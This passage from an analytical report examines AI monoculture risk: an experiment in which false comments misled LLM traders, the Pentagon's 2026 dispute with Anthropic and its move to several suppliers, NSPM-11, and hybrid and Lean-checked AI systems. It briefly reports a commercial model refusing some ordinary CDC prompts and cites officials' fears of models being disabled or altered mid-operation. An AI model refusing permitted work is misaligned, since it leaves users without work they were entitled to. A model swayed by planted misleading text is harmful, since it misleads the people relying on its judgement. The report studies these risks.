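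When the models had sound information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. With only language models trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three by general measures, but it placed smaller orders in response to a given gap, so the price took longer to adjust. The traders' similarity did no harm here because they were all making the same correct trade.

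The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. A trader should buy, but one who believes the comments will value the asset at only about 92 to 96 and sell.

As the share of language models grew, the price moved further from the true value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction. When the comments were a neutral mixture of good and bad news, all of the three models' orders did.

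This shows that a market can go badly wrong when everyone acts on the same false story. It does not show how much a mix of models would have helped, because each market contained at most one language model and every trader read comments from the same pool. Human traders who believed the comments would have sold too. A fund whose fixed rule ignored commentary would have kept buying, which favors method diversity, but it would also have missed true news.

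The market was much simpler than a real one, with only one asset and no traders trying to profit from others' mistakes, as a hedge fund would. The researchers ran each version of the false-comment experiment only three times. Their models were also older or smaller than the best available in September 2026, and newer ones might be harder to mislead. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share values, as a real case of trading algorithms moving together. It happened long before anyone traded with language models, so algorithms that follow similar rules can be enough to cause such a crash.

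### What financial regulators have said

The Bank of England had raised the same concern before these experiments, in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*. It warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend at the wrong prices. It also warned that firms using advanced AI to trade might take similar positions and then act alike in a crisis, making it worse. At the time, it saw no sign that autonomous AI trading was widespread.

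The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which advises the G20 group of major economies, has focused more on suppliers. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector*, includes a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few outside companies. The report highlights three sources of vulnerability: how essential a service is, how few companies provide it, and how hard it would be to replace. But regulators have little information to work with. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB told the G20 that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets are particularly difficult to monitor.

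Some British figures appeared in November 2026, from the survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives the share of firms' most important AI systems that come from outside suppliers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports further results:

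| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI agents | 80% |
| Firms that give agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
| Cloud and computing relationships that are with just three suppliers | 79% |
| Firms that say they understand their suppliers' AI systems in depth | 24% |
| Firms that rely mainly on suppliers' own assurances about safety | 81% |

Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents carry out trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they described their own practices, so the figures are approximate. The survey suggests that British finance is already exposed to a supplier's outage or faulty update, while the kind of market Ross and colleagues simulated is still some way off.

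The Bank has nevertheless become more concerned. In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in AI were deepening the connections between financial firms "through common technologies and providers".

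To find out whether firms with different suppliers would all sell on the same day, a regulator would have to give their systems the same scenarios and compare the decisions. Ross and colleagues recommend testing whole groups of models this way, in addition to the usual tests of individual models.

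## The Pentagon's reliance on one AI supplier in 2026

The Bank of England surveyed British firms on how far they depended on outside AI suppliers. In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discovered how far it depended on one such supplier when it banned the company behind the only frontier model on its most secret networks. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time.

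### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The supplier is Anthropic, a San Francisco company whose large language model is called Claude. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on classified military networks. Judge Rita Lin gives the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

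Military users could use Claude through the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform owned by the data company Palantir. Maven combines information from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools, among them language models, turn this into recommendations, including targets to strike.

The Pentagon had already lost one AI supplier in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. Google had been the project's main industry partner since it began in 2017, and Palantir took over the contract.

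By early March 2026, US Central Command was using Claude through Maven in its campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the system generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and its opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures do not show how often the system's recommendations were right.

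### The dispute over limits on use

Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform that gives staff AI tools for unclassified work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

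Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that the limits were based on what the company knew about its models' failures, not on doubts about the military's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

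The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no contractor should have a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits.

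Another of Michael's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

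On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws.

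### Two courts and two kinds of control

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because challenges under each law had to go to a different court. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one designation, the government-wide ban, and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon's conduct also undermined its case. Hegseth had threatened to use an emergency law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk, Michael told the company that a deal was "very close".

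On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader, and the majority read it as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever the motive. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its terms is not a saboteur.

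Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force in the meantime.

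The two cases also clarified how much control a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask it. The Pentagon stopped disputing this and focused on future versions, which Anthropic could train to behave differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that concern, saying the Pentagon cannot use models that stay "trapped in amber".

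A deployed model can keep running without its supplier, unlike an online service such as Microsoft's email. If Anthropic had gone out of business in February, the Pentagon could have kept using its copies of Claude, though they would have gradually fallen behind newer models. It would have had time to find a replacement. The Pentagon faced a deadline in 2026 because of the government's own ban.

### How hard it was to remove Claude

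Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency with a prepared fallback would have done before the ban.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, and also applied the ban to contractors. On 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

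The 180 days ended at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". In late October Toh and Mullins still doubted that the military had ended its reliance on Anthropic's technology. But the press reports they cite about difficulties in removing Claude date from March, so those reports do not contradict Michael's later account. Michael's figure is a rough estimate from an official with an interest in showing that the change had gone well.

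Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. If so, the forced change may have improved the service. But these are one official's impressions, and the version of Claude the military had may not have been the best available.

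At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Other vendors did exist, but none had a model ready on the most secret networks, so the Pentagon had no immediate replacement for Claude there. The phase-out period let it keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives. It would not have had that time if it had found a dangerous flaw in Claude and needed to stop using it the same day.

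### More suppliers and a presidential memorandum

On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. At the end of August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil.

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He said the leading company changes every month or so, so a military with only one supplier may be left with a model that has fallen behind. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it does not require using several at once. If every unit moves to the leading model, the Pentagon will again depend mostly on one model, even with eight suppliers. Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military was already relying more on OpenAI.

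On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations. This criticism is only partly fair, because although agencies began using Claude under President Biden, the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov and signed the $200 million agreement after Trump took office.

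The table gives the main requirements that bear on suppliers and testing.

| Subject | What NSPM-11 requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Agencies must revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors | 3 October 2026 |
| Power to disable | Agencies must ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval | None given |
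| Ending contracts | Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year | None given |
| Test facilities | Officials must plan secure computing centres and a test range for national security AI | 3 September 2026 |
| Testing methods | The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI | 3 October 2026 |

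Officials could meet these deadlines without publishing anything. They have to submit the testing methods for review before publication, and an annex due on 3 September is classified.

The clause on disabling systems covers a power that Anthropic did not have over its deployed models. It matters more for AI that a company runs on its own computers, since the company could cut off access. The clause also requires that agencies know about and approve any material change, including new versions. But approval is useful only if testing can reveal how the new version behaves. A contract cannot guarantee that a company will keep improving its model or stay in business.

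A model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The no-disable clause would not by itself prevent such refusals. The Pentagon would need to find them by testing each model on the department's own work.

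The clause on ending contracts could make the Pentagon's AI supply less diverse. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, puts more weight on the government's bargaining position. Washington cannot build frontier models itself, so it uses contracts, testing and competing suppliers to limit any one company's power over it.

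### How different the new suppliers are

The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, counts eight companies in the May agreements but does not name them. The eight could include companies that rent out computing power or sell software that runs on another company's model, so there could be fewer than eight models among them.

The roles of three companies are clearer. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT and xAI supplies Grok for both Maven and GenAI.mil. In June, the Pentagon was testing Google's models for classified work. The table compares the three companies at the five levels of monoculture.

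| Level | OpenAI, Google and xAI |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Different companies |
| Model | Different models |
| Training data | Mostly undisclosed, but likely to overlap |
| Method | The same, since all three supply large language models |
| Hardware or platform | ChatGPT and Grok share Maven |

The Pentagon has gained diversity at the top two levels but none in method, and at least two of the models depend on the same platform. Maven also contains other kinds of AI, and Toh and Mullins mention Clarifai, a computer vision specialist, among the companies involved after Google left. But software that finds vehicles in photographs does a different job from a language model that summarises intelligence reports, so neither can catch the other's mistakes.

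### Withdrawals, outages and shared misjudgements

Having several cleared suppliers is clearly better than having one if a supplier withdraws or the government bans it. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, partly because it had to clear and test other models first. ChatGPT and Grok already run in Maven, so the Pentagon should be able to replace either much faster. This depends on staff using both models regularly, because staff who have never used the second model will need time to adapt their instructions and check its answers.

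But suppliers' withdrawals may be correlated. Google left Project Maven because its staff objected to the work, and in March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They acted in a personal capacity, and their employers continued to work with the Pentagon. Still, one unpopular operation could cause protests at several companies in the same week.

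The government's contract terms also link the suppliers. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so a dispute over its meaning could affect all the suppliers at once. Henderson warned in the dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That threat may make suppliers less likely to leave, but it may also discourage companies from bidding.

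An outage can stop a model even when the supplier and the customer both want to keep it running. A second model helps if it runs on separate equipment, but not if the fault is in Maven itself. Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. A dispute with Palantir, or a faulty update to its software, could cut users off from every model on the platform. Toh and Mullins regard dependence on Palantir as deeper than the reliance on Anthropic, and want the government to rebuild its ability to run key parts of its own AI systems, especially the data.

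A failure would be hardest to notice if every model misjudged the same situation. Suppose Maven's records still list a building as an arms depot, although it became a clinic last year. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok could all read that record and recommend a strike. An officer who asked a second model for confirmation would get it, and might feel more certain. Even models with no training data in common could make this mistake, because they would all rely on the same false record.

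Most evidence on shared errors comes from civilian tests, in which changing supplier removed only a small part of the overlap. The overlap could be larger or smaller in military targeting. Michael compared ChatGPT, Grok and Claude on speed and users' preferences, which don't show whether the three fail on the same cases.

Models with high error rates would sometimes fail together even if they had nothing in common. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. If two models each failed independently on 27 per cent of the questions, both would fail on about 7 per cent. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

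The Pentagon could measure how often its cleared models fail together by testing them all on past cases in which it now knows the truth, including some with outdated or deliberately false information. NSPM-11 calls for standard testing methods and for reliable, robust AI, but its public text does not require agencies to check whether different models fail on the same cases. A model could therefore pass every individual test and still add little as a check on the others.

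### Testing more models at greater speed

More suppliers means more testing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon expanded its list without adding enough evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity. Until the ban, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it for use. If eight companies each released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 models a year to evaluate, compared with four from a single company. They would also have 28 pairs of models to check for shared errors, although they could compare them all by giving every model the same set of cases.

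The Pentagon has also shortened the time for testing. Its January 2026 AI strategy called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry think this could eventually slow adoption, because soldiers will avoid a model if nobody has established when it fails. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its main AI projects.

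Some of their criticism of NSPM-11 goes too far. The memorandum assigns the testing methods to the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence, although they say it names no office responsible for making sure AI is safe to use. Its public text also contains no requirement that agencies deploy new models within a month. The 30-day target they attribute to it comes from the January strategy. They are right that the memorandum provides no money for testing. Only Congress can provide that money, and Nguyen urges it to fund independent evaluation.

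There is a serious case for moving fast. NSPM-11 argues that America's competitors are already using AI in military and intelligence work, and that American forces should not have worse tools than the public. One defence official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official attributed the difference to restrictions within GenAI.mil, such as the lack of a connection to an email inbox, so a better model alone would not close the gap. Kane and Chaudhry themselves agree that many of the old barriers to adoption should have been removed long ago.

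Delay also prolongs the use of the old model, so if the new one makes half as many mistakes, each extra month of testing means twice as many mistakes that month. Frequent replacement also helps a military worried about its suppliers, because staff who change models regularly will know how to do it in an emergency.

That argument is strongest for work that people can easily check, such as drafting a report or searching regulations. It is weaker for targeting, where an error may be irreversible and the system's speed leaves people less time to notice it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had to review them all, the officer would be tempted to accept a second language model's approval instead of checking each target properly. The Pentagon could move quickly on office work but require that each target be checked by a different method before a strike,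 such as comparing its coordinates with a separately maintained list of protected sites. That list would need its own staff and sources, because a list copied from Maven would repeat Maven's errors.

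## The national research bet on large language models

The Pentagon can add suppliers of language models within months, but it can buy a different method only if researchers have already developed one. A country's research spending therefore limits how much method diversity its armed forces can have later. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that the United States was relying too heavily on one technique. It called this a research "monoculture" and contrasted it with China's broader approach.

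### The argument for a wider portfolio

American and European companies had put billions of dollars into language models, hoping to reach general AI, which would match or exceed most human cognitive skills. Hannas and colleagues thought the models might never reach that level, and that the rush had drawn attention and academic research away from other approaches. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said in 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". If progress on the models stopped, Western developers would have no alternative ready.

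China was also investing in language models, but it was funding other approaches too, including brain-inspired AI, which copies features of biological nervous systems, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in its surroundings, often through a robot. Hannas and colleagues compared this broader investment with China's early decision to back solar power, after which it came to make at least 75 per cent of the world's solar panels.

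Their evidence begins with statements by leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, likened China's progress with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Tang Jie, founder of the language-model company Zhipu, was less dismissive and thought there was still a long way to go in making models larger, but that doing so would not guarantee general AI.

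Government plans also mentioned alternatives to large models. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued a plan with five items on general AI. Four concerned large models, and the fifth called for "new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied AI. A year later the city's Haidian district, which has about 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI.

Finally, the researchers searched for Chinese papers published since 2021 that mentioned both language models and general AI. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 that addressed weaknesses of language models.

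This evidence shows that prominent Chinese scientists had doubts and that officials took them seriously, but the report gives no spending figures for the different approaches, so it is unclear how China divided its money. The paper search is also a poor measure of variety. About half of the 24 highlighted papers have titles about testing, adapting or explaining language models, and only three titles mention brain-inspired methods. American researchers publish similar criticisms, and the report does not include the same search of their work.

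Hannas and colleagues recommended that the US government and research institutions support several approaches to general AI. They also wanted closer monitoring of Chinese research through public sources.

### Mathematical results since the report

On technical grounds, Hannas and colleagues argued that language models have no explicit mechanism for reasoning. Developers train the models to predict the next word, and Hannas and colleagues saw no theoretical basis for expecting this to produce reasoning. Getting a model to work step by step improved its answers, but in their view did not supply a "reasoning engine". They cited a puzzle test on which people solved about 80 per cent of the tasks and the best AI systems about 30 per cent.

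AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The next month it released 722 mathematics papers. On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the 1859 hypothesis places certain zeros of a mathematical function on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

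The lack of a separate reasoning component did not prevent these results. The researchers did use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so a defender of the 2025 report could reply that a language model did not produce the results alone. But Lean's checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so something else has to find it.

About 55 per cent of OpenAI's 722 papers also came without Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Authors have retracted three of those papers, less than 1 per cent, because of a sign error, though readers may yet find more mistakes.

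Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can often check it. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how well a model would judge an enemy's intentions from incomplete reports.

### What China has built

Recent Chinese systems use the same basic technique as American ones. *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes Spark-X2.6, which iFlytek released in October. It is a large language model with 293 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it runs on Chinese hardware. MiniMax, another Chinese company, has released a language model, M4. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 only 50 marks out of 100 and mainly blamed a shortage of computing power.

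China's other programmes have produced real work, but no rival to language models. The best-known brain-inspired project, SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, borrows from the way neurons send brief pulses and change over time. But SpikingBrain is itself a family of language models, as *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, and its main advantage is that it starts answering long prompts sooner. Like the Go program with a vision transformer, it has a new architecture but is still a trained neural network.

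Other results are further from general AI. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that a Peking University team built a brain-mimicking chip for modelling brain structures, which the team says is up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 processor. 魏 (2026) reports in *WRC2026* that brain-inspired computing in robotics is starting with perception and low-level control, not planning.

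Total investment in Chinese brain-inspired AI is just over 3 billion yuan, or roughly $420 million, according to *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (冀, 2026). Venture capitalists put more than $36 billion into generative AI, which includes language models, in 2023 alone. The Chinese figure may leave out state research grants, but it suggests that China, too, has concentrated on language models. In the same interview, the neuroscientist Zhang Xu, who promotes the brain-inspired approach, says that it lacks trained people and has not yet spread through industry.

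Two years is a short time for basic research, so these programmes may still succeed, and a country can reasonably pay for a fallback it never needs. But by late 2026 China had not gained the advantage that Hannas and colleagues thought its alternatives might bring.

### The case for concentration

Language models have improved as developers have used more data and computing power, so dividing a budget among several methods leaves less for the one that works best. The loss depends on how much goes to the other methods. Suppose that ten times as much computing power cuts a model's errors by 20 per cent. A country that moved half of its computing power to other methods would then have a model with about 7 per cent more errors. Moving only 5 per cent would raise errors by about 0.5 per cent. Returns to scale are therefore a good argument against an even split but a weak one against a small reserve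 for other methods.

A small reserve may not be enough to build the tools that an unfamiliar method needs. Language-model developers share many of their tools. Huawei, for instance, contributed a plug-in to vLLM, a free program for running language models, so that its chips could work with software that many developers already use. 赵 (2026) reports in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* that the SpikingBrain team, by contrast, had to work out almost everything from scratch, from basic operations to the training software, when it trained its models on 512 Chinese processors. Much of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar chips, so it would have affected an ordinary language model too.

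Alternative methods also need researchers. Some of the SpikingBrain students feared that such a difficult project would delay their degrees. Long-term state funding let the group continue, and its leader, Li Guoqi, says it freed the team from constantly searching for grants. American universities could offer similar support, but researchers who work on a weaker method are not available to improve a stronger one.

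Whether the reserve is worth funding depends on the chance of needing it and the chance that it would work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that language models stop improving, and a 20 per cent chance that the reserve has by then produced a good replacement. The chance of both is only 2 per cent. If the reserve cost 5 per cent of the research budget, the replacement would have to be worth more than two and a half times the whole budget to justify the expense. It might be worth that much to a country that depends on AI for its defence. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but progress in 2026 has made an early halt look less likely.

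### Stalled progress and shared flaws

The 2025 report claims both that language models will stop improving before they reach general AI and that they may keep improving but still all have the same kind of flaw. These claims need different evidence. Hannas and colleagues argue that invented facts result from the way language models generalise from their training data. If so, all language models would have this flaw, and a customer could not avoid it by changing supplier.

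The mathematical results count heavily against the claim that progress was about to stop, but they do little to weaken the claim about shared flaws. A model can prove a famous theorem and still make the same mistake as other models on another task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, and KataGo was already better than any human at Go when it lost to an attacker that played like a novice.

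If progress on language models stalled, replacing them would require a new technique that could do most of what they do, and developing one is slow and expensive. Protecting a system against a shared flaw requires only a second method that catches the errors that matter, even if that method is much weaker overall. Amateur Go players, for example, are much weaker than KataGo but could beat the program that attacked it. So the case for method diversity in a weapon or a power grid is stronger than the case for a national programme to replace language models.

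### Hybrid systems and small data in defence

Before neural networks became dominant, many AI systems were symbolic. Their programmers wrote facts and rules, and a reasoning program drew conclusions from them. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argues for combining the two methods because they have different weaknesses. Neural networks are hard to interpret and can fail unexpectedly. Developers can give firm assurances about symbolic systems, but these systems cope badly with real-world uncertainty.

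A system that combines them is called neuro-symbolic. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, give a general formula for one part of such a system:

y = g(f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), z)

The x's are inputs, such as measurements from a camera. The network multiplies them by weights (the w's), adds a constant b, and applies a function f to get a score. The letter z stands for a symbolic rule, and g combines the rule with the score to give the output y.

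How much protection the rule gives depends on the choice of g. Suppose a drone's network scores a building as 97 per cent likely to be an arms depot, but a rule forbids strikes at its coordinates. If g gives the rule an absolute veto, the drone cannot attack. If g only lowers the score by a few points, a high score can still override the rule.

The rule also needs its own source of information, just as a list of protected sites would if it were used to check Maven's targets. If the rule relies on the network to recognise a clinic, it fails when the network gets this wrong.

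DARPA began funding such systems in the 2023 financial year through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR), and announced the research teams that September. The team at the research institute SRI received $5.4 million. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* lists resistance to deliberately altered inputs among the programme's requirements for a trustworthy system. Executive Gov reports that DARPA wanted a demonstration in which an autonomous system would map a busy urban area and identify friendly, hostile and neutral parties, along with dangerous and safe routes.

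The public case for ANSR rests more on this reasoning than on measured performance. In 2024, *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* described the programme as "still in its early stages" but expected it to transform military AI. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, Vanderbilt University's page for a project with a 2023 contract, is more cautious, saying that researchers have yet to substantiate the claimed advantages in "convincing, scaled examples". A useful test would compare a hybrid with the same neural network on its own, and count how many of the network's errors the symbolic part caught and how many correct answers it blocked.

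Armed forces may also need methods that work with little data. A navy might have only a few recordings of a new enemy submarine. In Defense One's *Don’t Neglect ‘Small-Data’ AI*, the analyst Vincent Carchidi recommended buying such methods gradually, starting with transfer learning and moving on to neuro-symbolic systems. In transfer learning, a developer trains a model on a large general dataset and then adjusts it with a small specialised one.

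Transfer learning solves a shortage of data, but the adjusted model is still a neural network, so it does not provide a second method. A physical model of how sound travels underwater would be a more independent check on the navy's classifier, and it would need no recordings of the submarine.

### A language model checked by Lean

The clearest working example of a system that combines two methods comes from mathematics. A language model writes a proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel, a small program based on fixed rules of logic, checks every step. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof and the model can try again. The kernel is not trained on data, so it does not share the model's tendencies or the gaps in its training.

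This allows an unreliable model to produce reliable results. Suppose 99 of every 100 proofs that a model writes are wrong. If a second language model approves every correct proof and one in ten of the wrong ones, about 91 per cent of the approved proofs will be wrong. If a checker instead accepts every correct proof and only one in a million of the wrong ones, about one in 10,000 accepted proofs will be wrong.

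The checker cannot verify that the model has proved the intended theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean's natural numbers include zero, so that statement would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 cases, the Lean code that OpenAI released with a paper did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

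A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its proof in ordinary language. The mismatch does not undermine the Lean proof, but readers cannot treat the Lean check as confirmation of the written argument. They also prove that no computer program can reliably resolve every ambiguity when translating mathematical prose. This result concerns all possible texts, so it does not show how often translations go wrong in practice.

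Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's main mathematical library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them, and an incident in July 2026 showed the value and limits of this approach. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the false proof because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey had written separately in another language, also accepted it.

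*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in Nanoda. Separate authorship gave some protection, since Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, gave none because its author had copied the part of the kernel's design that contained the bug.

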